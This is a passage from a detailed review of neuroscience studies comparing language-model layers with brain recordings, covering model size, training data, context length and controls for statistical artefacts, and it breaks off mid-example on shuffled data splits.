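
To explain why the best layer moves, Hong and colleagues draw on earlier work that divides a model's processing into two phases. In the first phase, the early and middle layers combine words with their context into increasingly abstract meanings, which are useful for many tasks and match the brain well. In the second, the later layers specialise in predicting the next word, and their embeddings become less like brain activity. The researchers argue that larger models need no more layers than small ones for the first phase. Their extra layers would then belong to the second phase, so the first would end at a lower relative depth.

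The GPT-Neo results fit this account because the layer counts are similar: three-quarters of the smallest model's 12 layers is nine, and a quarter of the largest model's 44 is 11. The OPT models fit less well. Antonello and colleagues used layer 9 of 12 for the smallest model and layer 33 of 48 for the 30-billion-parameter model. If the best layer marks the end of the first phase, that phase is more than three times as long in the larger model.

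Hong and colleagues also consider that large models may make little use of their later layers. They looked for the two phases directly by correlating embeddings from different layers. In their replies to the reviewers of *Scale matters*, they report signs of the phases in some models but no consistent result across families. The account is therefore plausible but largely untested by their data.

If the account is right, a large model may process language in the same order as the brain only in its early layers. The MEG results suggest that the similarity extends deeper, at least in timing, since the largest Pythia model had a temporal score of 0.96 over layers from 10% to 90% of its depth. Raugel and colleagues also found their best matches at about 60% depth, not in the first quarter. Comparing the eight Pythia models would show whether the best layers in MEG also move towards the input as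 models grow.

### Why an unchanged best lag does not contradict the MEG result

Model size had no significant effect on the lag at which each electrode's activity was easiest to predict. With the smallest GPT-Neo model, prediction was best 25 milliseconds before word onset in the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, 225 milliseconds after onset in its anterior part, and about 350 milliseconds after at the temporal pole and in Broca's area. With the largest model, prediction peaked in these regions in a similar order.

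This may seem to conflict with the MEG finding that the temporal score rises with size, but the two results concern different quantities. The best lag is the lag of the single highest alignment score, so it depends only on the best layer. The temporal score uses the peak lag of every layer but ignores how high each one peaks. Here is an invented example with five layers per model:

| Relative depth | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Temporal score |
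|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak lag in a small model (ms) | 350 | 425 | 300 | 350 | 375 | -0.09 |
| Peak lag in a large model (ms) | 300 | 350 | 375 | 425 | 450 | 0.99 |

Suppose the small model matches the brain best at 70% depth and the large one at 30%. The best lag is then 350 milliseconds in both, but only the large model has a clear layer order.

The podcast results rule out one simple version of the shared path, in which a given relative depth corresponds to the same moment in the brain's response whatever the model's size. If peaks came 3 milliseconds later for every percentage point of depth in every model, moving the best layer from 75% to 25% would move the best lag 150 milliseconds earlier. Hong and colleagues found no significant shift. Their 200-millisecond averaging window could blur such a change, but it should not hide a consistent one.

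The results could be compatible if small models have no clear layer order, as the lowest Pythia score suggests, or if timing depends on the number of layers a word has passed through rather than relative depth. In the second case, layer 9 of a 12-layer model and layer 11 of a 44-layer model would match the brain at about the same time.

### A direct test with the podcast data

The podcast recordings are public, and Hong and colleagues have already fitted regressions for every layer of the GPT-Neo models at 161 lags. Calculating each model's temporal score from these results would show whether the score rises with model size in ECoG too. The smallest model has 12 layers, enough for the MEG analysis, which requires nine different layers.

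The test would need to take every embedding at the same position in the text. Goldstein and colleagues took it at the previous word, while Hong and colleagues took it at the word itself. This choice could affect the timing considerably. The layers' peak lags averaged about 150 milliseconds in both halves of Broca's area in the Goldstein study, while the best lags in the Hong study were about 350 milliseconds, but the two studies also used different models and words. The test should also use the same words for every model, because the clearest layer order in the Goldstein study came from words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly.

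Four models are too few for a reliable correlation between size and temporal score. Comparing the smallest and largest models electrode by electrode, while allowing for differences between patients, would use the data better. Running the Pythia models on the podcast would also allow a direct comparison with the MEG scores.

The inferior frontal gyrus is the best place to look because it has the most electrodes and showed a strong layer order for both predicted and unpredicted words in the earlier study. If larger models had a higher temporal score there but the same best lag, that would confirm that both results hold in the same recordings. If the score did not rise, the MEG effect might depend on combining signals from the whole head, on predicting the model from the brain, or on the shorter context of 50 words. Rerunning the podcast analysis with 50 words of context would test the last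 explanation.

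## The effect of more training data

The MEG study did not vary the amount of training text. Other researchers have studied its effect by comparing a model with the brain repeatedly during the model's training. The match improves quickly early in training and then changes much less. Nearly all of this work measures alignment scores rather than the order of processing.

### A child's amount of text

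Critics often object to language models as models of the brain because the models learn from far more text than any person encounters. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, tested whether a model needs that much text to predict brain responses well. They trained four copies of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words respectively, then used each to predict the fMRI responses of people reading short passages. Some estimates suggest that children hear up to about 100 million words by age ten, though another is nearer 20 million.

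The model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity about as well as a fully trained GPT-2, while the models trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse. A second experiment tested checkpoints of a GPT-2 model trained on 9 billion tokens, and the match with brain activity stopped improving after about 1 billion.

The GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words went through its text more than ten times, so its result does not mean that GPT-2 learns as efficiently as a child. It processed 1.9 billion tokens in total, while the model trained on 10 million words processed only 262 million. The better model therefore had both more varied text and more training, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Comparing checkpoints raises a similar problem, because a later checkpoint has processed more text but has also had more weight updates.

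### The training curve

AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked the match in much finer steps, testing eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 checkpoints between random weights and the full 300 billion training tokens. They used five sets of brain recordings, four from fMRI and one from ECoG.

Their analysis covers the brain's language network, a group of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They applied a similar test to the models and kept a fixed number of units (single numbers within a layer) that responded selectively to language. They used these units to predict brain activity for stories or topics not used to fit the regression, then divided each alignment score by the noise ceiling.

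For the first 128 million tokens, the alignment score stays close to that of an untrained model. It then rises steeply, peaks at about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and levels off. The curves look similar for small and large models. On their project page, however, AlKhamissi and colleagues place the peak between 2 and 8 billion tokens and note that some scores decline afterwards.

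The GPT-2 results fit this curve well. By the end of training, the 10-million-word model had processed only enough tokens to reach the start of the steep rise, while the 100-million-word model had processed enough to get close to the top.

Untrained models already match the brain fairly well, so training improves the match less than one might expect. On the same passages that Hosseini and colleagues used, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained networks matched the brain better if they combined information from several words than if they used only the last one.

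To see what happens beyond 300 billion tokens, the researchers also tested SmolLM2-360M, a small model from another family, at 16 checkpoints between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Its average score was 0.50 at the first checkpoint and 0.54 at the last, and stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 throughout.

### Formal and functional competence

To explain why the score levels off, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared it with two kinds of ability. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules, for example that "the keys are here" is correct and "the keys is here" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language together with reasoning and knowledge of the world, such as to work out what will happen to a dropped glass.

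Two collections of tests measured formal competence. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. SyntaxGym adds 31 more grammar tests. Six other tests measured functional competence, covering world knowledge, social and physical reasoning, and common sense. In these, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability.

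Formal competence rises early in training and then levels off, much like the alignment score, while functional competence develops later and is still growing at the end. Across checkpoints, formal competence predicted the alignment score significantly better than functional competence did (p ≈ 0.002). SmolLM2 showed the same difference in growth at a later stage, with its average accuracy staying at about 0.80 on the formal tests and rising unevenly from 0.52 to 0.57 on the functional tests.

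This shows only that two curves have a similar shape, but AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that formal competence drives alignment early in training. Anything that a model learns early and then stops improving at would track the alignment score about as well. The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test gives that value whenever all ten folds of a cross-validation favour formal competence, and those folds share most of their training data.

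The alignment score also starts to rise before formal competence does, which is some evidence against a causal explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that tests with right and wrong answers may miss gradual improvements. This is plausible, and they could check it by measuring the difference in the probabilities a model gives the two sentences in each pair, instead of counting correct answers.

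Another fMRI study, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, attributes the match mainly to the meanings of words. Both findings could be right if models learn word meanings and grammar during the same period. Measuring knowledge of word meanings at each Pythia checkpoint would show whether that knowledge tracks the alignment score as closely as knowledge of grammar does.

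### Do models outgrow the language network?

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that language models first learn the kind of linguistic knowledge that the human language network represents. In their view, the models then acquire abilities that people rely on other brain areas for, and become better than people at predicting the next word.

As further evidence, they report that the alignment score correlates with next-word prediction and with behavioural alignment only up to about 2 billion training tokens. Behavioural alignment measures how well a model's errors in predicting each word match the reading times of 180 people. In larger models, its correlation with the alignment score becomes negative late in training.

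The fading correlations are weak evidence because, once the alignment score has levelled off, most of its remaining variation may be noise, which would not correlate with anything. The negative correlation is more interesting, but it is based on small changes in an almost flat curve.

The plateau could also come partly from the recordings. The table below compares SmolLM2's average scores at its first four checkpoints (250 billion to 1 trillion tokens) and its last four (3.25 to 4 trillion). The noise ceilings are correlations, and the scores are expressed as fractions of those ceilings. The passages have two ceilings because they come from two experiments.

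| Material | Recording | Noise ceiling | First four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, read | fMRI | 0.09 and 0.14 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Six-word sentences, read | fMRI | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Eight-word sentences, read | ECoG | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Eight stories, heard | fMRI | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Two stories, heard | fMRI | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the short passages, the model starts at the estimated ceiling, so further improvement would be hard to detect. On the two stories, the score is so close to zero that it provides almost no information about training. An average over all five datasets could therefore look flat even if the model were still becoming more like the brain.

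The six-word sentences are the best test because they have the highest ceiling and the model reaches only about half of it. The score on these sentences rose by 0.05, but it sometimes changed by more than that from one checkpoint to the next. Because the model stays well below the ceiling, noise in the recordings doesn't explain the whole plateau. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly say that current models leave room for improvement on these datasets.

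A bigger limitation is that the study looks only at the language network. If models go on to learn reasoning and world knowledge, they might become more like the brain areas people use for those abilities. The researchers expect this of the multiple demand network, which is involved in logical reasoning, but did not test it because the available reading and listening tasks don't engage it reliably. They did test the primary visual cortex as a control, and the score there hardly changed during training.

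Their method also selects language-related units within the model, partly to exclude units that store knowledge or support reasoning, so it is less surprising that functional competence is only weakly related to the score. The results are good evidence that a few billion tokens are enough for most of the match with the language network, but they can't show that models stop becoming more like the brain as a whole. Testing that would require recordings of people solving problems that demand reasoning, with a separate brain response for each problem.

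### Regions that align at different stages

In *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network*, a conference abstract that gives few details, Duan, Wang and Cai (2026) propose that different brain regions and tasks align at different stages of training. They compared 31 checkpoints of Pythia-410M with three of the fMRI datasets that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. Next-word prediction stopped improving at about 8 billion tokens, but the alignment score, which was halfway through its rise at 4 billion, didn't level off until near 100 billion.

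This is more than ten times later than the peak that AlKhamissi and colleagues found, although both studies used the same model and much of the same brain data. One possible reason is that Duan and colleagues chose the best layer for each region and checkpoint, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues used a fixed number of language-selective units. Duan and colleagues also included right-hemisphere regions. Until someone runs both methods on the same checkpoints, the claim that alignment levels off early is safer for the left-hemisphere language network than for the cortex in general.

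Duan and colleagues classify 6 of the 42 regions as aligning early, 8 as moderately delayed and 23 as late. The other 5 showed a weak or unusual pattern. Alignment came earliest in the left anterior temporal cortex and the angular gyrus, and later in frontal regions and several right-hemisphere regions. Responses to stories followed next-word prediction less closely than responses to single sentences did.

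Duan and colleagues think the late regions depend on more complex processing of meaning, grammar and whole conversations or stories. But noise could produce a similar pattern, because it is harder to tell when a weak score has stopped rising. They used the eight stories in the table above, where even a model trained on trillions of tokens reached only about 12% of the ceiling. Comparing regions with similar noise ceilings would help distinguish the two explanations.

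*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides partial support for a difference between temporal and frontal areas. The study tested four Pythia models at 19 checkpoints, using the six-word sentences. In the 1-billion-parameter model, layers 4 to 15 predicted brain activity better than the other layers. This advantage appeared early and stayed stable in temporal areas, but varied more in the inferior frontal gyrus. The exact timing is unclear, though. In a statistical test for sudden changes, the frontal shift came at training step 64, before the anterior temporal shift at step 512.

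### Comparisons with children

Training a model is sometimes compared to a child learning a language. In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) tested this comparison using electrodes implanted in 46 people with epilepsy, aged 2 to 46, who listened to *The Little Prince* in French. Brain activity contained information about speech sounds even in children aged 2 to 5. Information about words, such as how common they are and whether they are nouns or verbs, was weaker in this group than in older participants. Kries (2025) reports a similar pattern in a conference abstract on 42 children, in whom more symbolic features of speech developed later than acoustic ones.

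Evanson and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 before and after training on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training improved the match more in participants aged 6 to 11 (p = 0.02) and 12 or over (p = 0.04) than in the youngest group. They take this to mean that Llama learns representations that appear in the brain only as children get older.

The result fits that idea but does not establish that models and brains develop along the same path. The study included only an untrained and a fully trained model, so it can't show whether partly trained models resemble younger brains. The match also did not differ significantly between the two older groups. A stronger test would be to find the checkpoint that best matches each age group and see whether it comes later for older children.

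The study also compared a shallow and a deep layer, at 10% and 80% of each model's depth. Both layers matched brain activity for a similar length of time in Llama, but the deep layer matched for longer in wav2vec 2.0, which processes sound. This seems to conflict with the MEG study, which found a clear layer order in the Llama models but not in wav2vec 2.0. However, two layers are too few for a temporal score, and the duration of a match can stay the same even if its peak moves. The researchers suggest that Llama's two layers may not differ because its first layer already represents words.

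### How the order develops in a vision model

The best evidence about training and the order of processing comes from vision. In their study of DINOv3, Raugel and colleagues calculated all three measures of similarity at successive checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with MEG and fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. For each measure, they found the half-time, the point in training at which it reached half of its final value:

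| Measure | Final value | Half-time (share of training) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal score | 0.96 | 0.7% |
| Alignment score (fMRI) | 0.09 | 2% |
| Hierarchy alignment | 0.4 | 4% |

At the start of training, the temporal score and hierarchy alignment were negative, meaning deep layers tended to match early responses and early visual areas. The brain-like order therefore came from training and not simply from having many layers. It also developed while the overall match was still well below its final level, so a clear order in vision does not seem to require a fully developed match.

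However, the half-times are hard to compare across measures. A correlation can reach half of its final value while the order is still rough, and the alignment score started at 0.03, already a third of its final value. Finding when each measure nears its plateau would be more informative.

The match with early visual areas also developed before the match with the prefrontal cortex. Across regions, the half-time had a correlation of 0.91 with distance from the primary visual cortex. The match with responses in the first 200 milliseconds after the image appeared developed earlier in training than the match with responses after 1.5 seconds. The regions that took longest to match tended to expand most between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88). As with the children's recordings, this similarity in sequence doesn't show that the brain and the model learn in the same way.

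Raugel and colleagues also varied the kind of data while keeping the amount fixed. They trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain, but the model trained on everyday photographs scored highest on all three measures. A comparable experiment for language models would train identical models on equal amounts of, for example, conversation, scientific papers and computer code.

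### Indirect evidence about order in language

No published study seems to have tracked the temporal score across a language model's checkpoints, so the evidence that more training data gives language models a more brain-like order of processing is indirect. In the MEG study, Raugel and colleagues found this order in trained models but not in untrained ones, and higher alignment scores tended to go with higher temporal scores. If the temporal score also follows the alignment score during training, most of the order should develop within the first few billion tokens. But they found that relationship by comparing different models and context lengths, so it may not hold within a single model as it learns.

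Changes in individual layers also suggest that training could affect the order. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-2's early layers came close to their best match with the brain after about 100 million tokens, while its later layers took about 1 billion. With further training, the early and middle layers matched the brain less well. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, report a similar pattern in Pythia, where the middle layers peaked about 10% of the way through training and the deepest ones kept improving. Their evidence is weaker because they compared the model's response to image captions with fMRI recordings of people looking at the images. They also used centred kernel alignment, which AlKhamissi and colleagues found gives similar scores for real text and random tokens.

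These results show when in training each layer best matches the brain, but not when the match peaks during the brain's response to a word. Existing data could be used to test this directly. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) compared Pythia-6.9B with the podcast recordings at eight checkpoints between about 2 billion and 300 billion tokens. As training progressed, the best-matching layer settled at layer 12 of 32. They fitted a separate regression at each of 128 lags but reported only the score at the best lag. Taking every layer's peak lag from the same regressions would give a temporal score for each checkpoint.

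Their first checkpoint comes after much of the early rise in alignment, so the test would also need checkpoints from the first 2 billion tokens. Repeating the test with the smallest Pythia model would help separate the effects of size and data. If that model's temporal score stopped rising after a few billion tokens and stayed low, more training on the same kind of text would probably not give it a clear order.

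## How much context brain responses reflect

In the MEG study, the layer order became clearer as the model received more text, up to 1,000 words, or about seven minutes of audiobook. A listener can follow a story for that long but, unlike a transformer, probably doesn't keep every word available. Researchers estimate how much earlier text brain responses reflect by limiting a model to context windows of different lengths and comparing the alignment scores.

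### A short window and a running summary

*Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI recordings of 219 people listening to spoken stories. Language models predicted brain activity well only with context windows of up to a few dozen words. That is roughly 10 to 20 seconds of speech at the pace of the podcast in the ECoG studies.

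People can follow a plot for hours, so the brain must keep track of a story for longer than 20 seconds. Tikochinski and colleagues argue that it keeps older text in a different form. They built a model that combines the most recent words with a summary of the earlier text, which it updates as the story goes on. Combining the two significantly improved predictions of activity in higher-order regions, which combine information over long periods.

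Suppose the window is 30 words long and the listener has heard 600 words. If each word is one token, a 32-layer transformer that receives the whole text has a representation of each word in every layer, or 19,200 in total. With a running summary, it needs 960 representations for the 30 most recent words, plus the summary, however long the story gets. The exact wording of an early scene is lost, but the summary can still include the narrator's distrust of his neighbour.

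This is closer to how human memory seems to work. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* points out that people do not keep detailed linguistic representations of what they heard earlier, because their memory is limited. Mamba keeps less than the running-summary model, since it does not keep even the recent words in full.

The improvement suggests that higher-order regions carry information from before the short window, but it is weaker evidence that they store a summary. Both the summary and the activity in these regions change slowly, so the summary could improve the predictions partly by following slow changes, whatever it contains. Comparing it with a summary from a different story, which would change about as slowly but have the wrong content, would show how much the content matters.

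It is also unclear when the brain would update such a summary. According to *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event based time scales*, the cortex could revise its record of the context with every word or only when one event in the story ends and another begins. An earlier model with continuous updates best explained how different listeners' responses to a story come to resemble each other, quickly in areas with short timescales and later in areas with long ones.

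### Different windows for different regions

The best context window also varies across the cortex. In *Probing Brain Context-Sensitivity with Masked-Attention Generation*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) tested 21 window sizes from 1 to 45 tokens, using GPT-2 and fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*.

Even if each word in a transformer can use only the three words before it, information from outside that window can still reach it, because those three words may already contain information from words further back. This information spreads further with every layer. Pasquiou and colleagues prevented this by hiding the words outside the window from every word in the input.

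The alignment score rose with the length of the context window in most language regions, but not in the auditory, visual and motor cortex. The longest windows mattered most around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, in upper frontal regions and on the inner surface of the brain. The right hemisphere aligned best with longer windows than the left did.

A model trained on long texts might handle a five-word fragment badly because it has rarely seen one. In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2023), the same group avoided this problem by training separate versions of GPT-2 on sequences of 5, 15 and 45 tokens. The right hemisphere was again more sensitive to longer contexts. Both studies analysed the same 51 people listening to the same book, so their agreement is better evidence that the result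 holds across methods than that it holds for other listeners.

The amount of context that best explains brain activity also depends on whether a person is speaking or listening. In *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025) recorded eight Japanese speakers with fMRI while each talked freely with an experimenter for about three hours. As they increased the context from 1 to 32 seconds, the average score across the cortex rose and then fell. The speakers' own words explained the most brain activity with 1 to 4 seconds of context, and the words they heard with 16 to 32 seconds. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that speaking depends more on reacting quickly to the other person, while understanding depends more on what came before.

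In that analysis, the model processed each side of the conversation separately, so 32 seconds of context left out whatever the other person said in that time. When the model received both sides together, context length had no significant overall effect.

Short context windows in fMRI studies are also less restrictive than they seem. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, the regression in the conversation study combined embeddings from 2 to 7 seconds earlier, so even with one second of context it could use words spread over several seconds. A short window mainly stops these words from changing one another's embeddings.

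### Does more context always help?

The fMRI result with 219 listeners seems to conflict with studies in which more context improved the match:

| Study | Recording | Context | Effect of more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikochinski and colleagues | fMRI | Short and long windows | Good prediction only up to a few dozen words |
| Pasquiou and colleagues | fMRI | 1 to 45 tokens | Alignment score rises in most language regions |
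| Yamashita and colleagues | fMRI | 1 to 32 seconds | Average alignment score rises, then falls |
| Mischler and colleagues | ECoG | 1 to 100 tokens | Better models gain a clear advantage in hierarchy alignment |
| Raugel and colleagues | MEG | 1 to 1,000 words | Temporal score rises quickly up to about 50 words, then slowly |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the range of context tested. Several studies that found a benefit tested little or nothing beyond a few dozen words, and most of the improvement in MEG also came within the first 50 words. Raugel and colleagues cite the study by Tikochinski and colleagues as evidence that context improves the match with fMRI. The study supports that claim for short windows and for the running summary, but not for simply giving a language model more text.

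The slow improvement in MEG between 50 and 1,000 words concerns the order of the layers, which can become clearer even if no layer matches the brain more strongly. Raugel and colleagues report that the alignment score also rose with context, but that its correlation with context length was lower than the temporal score's 0.81. A correlation of 0.81 is only just significant, so the lower one is not significant. The MEG study therefore provides little evidence that very long contexts keep raising the alignment score.

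The direction of prediction also affects how to interpret the scores. The fMRI researchers predicted the same brain activity with every window, so a longer window could raise the score only by adding useful information. The MEG researchers predicted the embeddings from brain activity, so changing the context also changed what the regression had to predict. Longer contexts add slowly changing information, which may be easier to detect in a recording than the details of a single word, so the MEG score could rise without the model becoming more like the brain.

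fMRI is not too slow to detect the effects of long contexts, because the running summary improved predictions in the same kind of recording. If anything, fMRI can exaggerate them. Antonello and colleagues point out that a model with a 512-token window receives fewer tokens near the start of a story, and this reveals how long the scan has been running. Some voxels drift during the first minute of a scan, and the regression can learn to predict that drift. This inflated scores by up to 20%, mostly around the early auditory cortex, so the researchers excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story.

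This artefact makes long windows look better, so it can't explain why short windows worked best for Tikochinski and colleagues. It is also unlikely to explain the MEG result, because Raugel and colleagues removed frequencies below 0.1 hertz, and a drift lasting a minute is much slower than that.

Reading times provide separate evidence that distant text matters. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) compared how long people spent on each word with how improbable the word was under GPT-2. The fit was best with long contexts, although there was also a smaller peak at about two to four tokens. The result is compatible with a running summary, because a reader can be sensitive to distant text without storing it word for word.

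Researchers could test this directly with the ten-hour MEG recordings by giving a model either 1,000 words of context or 50 words and a running summary, then calculating the temporal score for each. If the scores were equally high, the layer order would not depend on a detailed record of the earlier text. If the summary gave a lower score, the details of distant words would probably matter for the timing of the match, even though they don't seem to help predict fMRI activity.

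### Attended and ignored speech

The amount of context that brain responses reflect also seems to depend on attention. In *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context*, Puffay, Mischler and colleagues (2026) analysed intracranial recordings from three epilepsy patients who heard two conversations at once and followed one, in 25 trials of about 44 seconds. The patients pressed a button when they noticed a repeated word in the conversation they were following. They caught 67% to 75% of the repetitions there and responded to at most 8% of those in the other conversation.

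The researchers gave Mistral 7B between 1 and 50 tokens of a conversation, or all of it up to that point, and used its tenth layer to predict brain activity. In two patients, the alignment score for the attended conversation was higher with the full context than with 15 tokens. For the ignored conversation, the score stopped rising at 10 tokens (about nine words, or three seconds of speech) and fell between 15 and 50 tokens.

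Puffay and colleagues suggest that long contexts add information that the patient's brain did not encode because the patient was not listening. The added words change the embedding, which makes it a worse predictor. Something similar might happen when people do listen to a story but no longer remember the exact words from a few minutes ago. This could explain why long windows predicted fMRI activity poorly.

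The content of the context mattered too. When the researchers replaced the text before each word with an equally long passage from another story, scores for the attended conversation fell in all three patients. For the ignored conversation, scores fell in one patient, rose in another, and did not change significantly in the third.

The estimate for ignored speech is uncertain. The third patient did not show the difference in context length, possibly because of poorly placed or less responsive electrodes. The statistical tests also treat a patient's electrodes as independent, which makes the p-values too low. Brief lapses in attention could explain the short range more simply, because a patient whose attention slipped to the other conversation for a few seconds would process only a few words of it. Results were similar after excluding trials with a detected lapse, but a conversation contained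 a repeated word only about every seven seconds, so the researchers may have missed short lapses.

Earlier EEG studies found no sign that the brain processes the language of ignored speech. Puffay and colleagues attribute this to noise in EEG recordings, which is plausible, but their study's three patients are too few to settle the disagreement. The trials, at about 138 words each, were also too short to show how much context the brain retains from attended speech.

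### Longer context in films

Longer context also helps to predict responses to films. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of four people watching feature films, and gave models clips of 3 to 24 seconds. With Qwen-2.5-Omni, which processes images and sound together, the alignment score rose from 0.67 for the shortest clips to 0.94 for the longest, on a scale where 1 is the estimated noise ceiling. DATE, another model that processes both, improved from 0.67 to 0.89. Models that process only images improved much less, from 0.58 to 0.62, so the gains do not come only from longer clips producing smoother embeddings, which suit the slow fMRI signal.

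These embeddings resemble a running summary more than a plain window of text. The researchers gave Qwen an instruction with each clip, such as to summarise the story, and averaged its activity while it generated the answer. Compared with no instruction, this raised the score by 0.07 for 3-second clips and by 0.23 for 18-second clips, so longer context helped more when the model also had to condense it.

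With Qwen, the back of the temporal lobe matched best with 6-second clips and the front with 12-second clips. Regions involved in following a narrative, such as the posterior cingulate cortex, matched best with 18 to 24 seconds. But with DATE, 12-second clips most often matched best in nearly all regions, including the posterior cingulate cortex. The best clip length therefore depends partly on the model and does not directly measure how long a region retains information.

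## Controls for artefacts of scale and of the stimulus

Larger models and longer contexts tend to raise alignment scores, but part of the increase can come from the regression or from simple properties of the text. Most controls for such artefacts test how high the scores are, and few test the order in which the layers peak.

### How a wider embedding can predict better

Suppose a voxel responds to word length, and each number in an embedding is mostly noise but has a correlation of 0.05 with word length. If the noise is independent and there is plenty of data, a regression that combines 512 such numbers can recover word length with a correlation of about 0.75. With 5,120 numbers, the correlation rises to 0.96 because combining more numbers cancels out more of the noise, even though no single number tracks word length any better.

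The numbers used to predict brain activity do not have to come from a trained model. Predicting brain activity from an untrained language model works like reservoir computing, in which engineers feed a sequence into a large network with random weights and train only a linear readout of its activity. The network mixes recent inputs in thousands of ways, and training the readout selects the useful mixtures.

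Researchers control for this in three ways:

- They give the regression the same number of features from every model.
- They compare each trained model with an untrained copy that has the same width and depth.
- They fit simple features of the text first, or together with the model, and count only the variance that the model adds.

### Equal numbers of features

AlKhamissi and colleagues kept the same number of language-selective units from every Pythia model. Under this control, the model with 6.9 billion parameters had a lower average alignment score than the one with 1 billion. Keeping more units raised the scores slightly but hardly changed the models' ranking. They conclude that size does not reliably predict alignment.

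However, a fixed number of units is a smaller share of a larger model. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept 128 units in a separate test of untrained networks. That would be 17% of the units in the smallest Pythia model's layers but 0.1% of those in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If a large model spreads the same information over more units, any 128 of them may contain less of it.

Principal components avoid this problem because each one combines all the numbers in a layer. Hong and colleagues reduced every embedding to 50 components, and larger models still predicted the podcast recordings better. The two studies used different recordings and different controls, so it is still unclear whether size helps when the number of features is equal.

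Raugel and colleagues also used 50 components. This equalises the number of features but not their content, because the directions in which embeddings vary most can differ between models. The components might mostly describe word frequency in one model and the topic of the passage in another. Fifty components are also 39% of the width of the smallest Pythia model and 1% of the width of the largest.

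The content of the 50 main components can also differ between layers of a single model, so a layer's peak time describes only those components. Repeating the MEG analysis with 10, 25 and 100 components would show whether the layer order depends on the number used.

### Untrained models of the same size

In their review of fMRI studies, López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that alignment tends to increase with model size, but they describe one study that challenges this, *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025), which compared trained models with untrained copies.

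One study first tested 25 trained models from five families, with embeddings of 768 to 9,216 dimensions, on two fMRI datasets and three reading-time datasets. Larger models predicted three of the five datasets significantly better. The study then tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, before and after training and at four depths. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models also predicted better at every depth, so part of the advantage of size appears without any learning.

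To isolate the effect of training, Lin and colleagues subtracted each untrained model's correlation from that of its trained copy. The difference shrank significantly as the models grew in 14 of 20 comparisons, which covered five datasets at four depths each. On three datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters. The noise ceiling probably does not explain the decline, because nearly all the scores stayed below it in the two datasets with an estimated ceiling.

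Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may process sentences less like people do, but they can't establish this by subtracting an untrained model's score from the trained model's. If the two models each explain 4% of the variance in a brain response, but 6% when combined, the difference between their scores is zero even though the trained model explains 2% of the variance that the untrained one doesn't. Only a regression that includes both models would detect this.

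The method may also favour wide untrained models. Many people read the same texts, and Lin and colleagues do not rule out that the training and test data contain different people's reading times for the same words. A random embedding with thousands of numbers can distinguish nearly every word in a story, so the regression could memorise how long people spend on each word without any knowledge of language.

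A stronger penalty on large weights would limit this. Lin and colleagues got the same pattern with ridge regression, but with penalties of only 0.1 and 1. With 100,000 observations and standardised, uncorrelated predictors, a penalty of 1 shrinks each weight by about 0.001%, so this test is nearly the same as the original one. Choosing the penalty from a wide range, as Raugel and colleagues did, would be more informative.

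The results still justify including untrained models in any comparison of sizes. The MEG study is less vulnerable to width effects because it predicts the model from the brain. Testing an untrained copy of each Pythia model would show whether training is necessary for the temporal score to rise with size.

### How a shuffled split leaks information

The way researchers divide their data can inflate scores too. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used:

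- fMRI recordings of ten people reading short passages
- ECoG recordings of five people reading 52 sentences of eight words each
- fMRI recordings of five people listening to eight stories

Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits, so the training and test data could contain sentences from the same passage. Here is an invented example of why this matters. A voxel responds more strongly throughout passage A than throughout passage B, perhaps because the participant became tired:

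| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 5 (test) | 6 | 5 | 6 (test) |
| Passage B | 1 | 2 (test) | 2 (test) | 1 |

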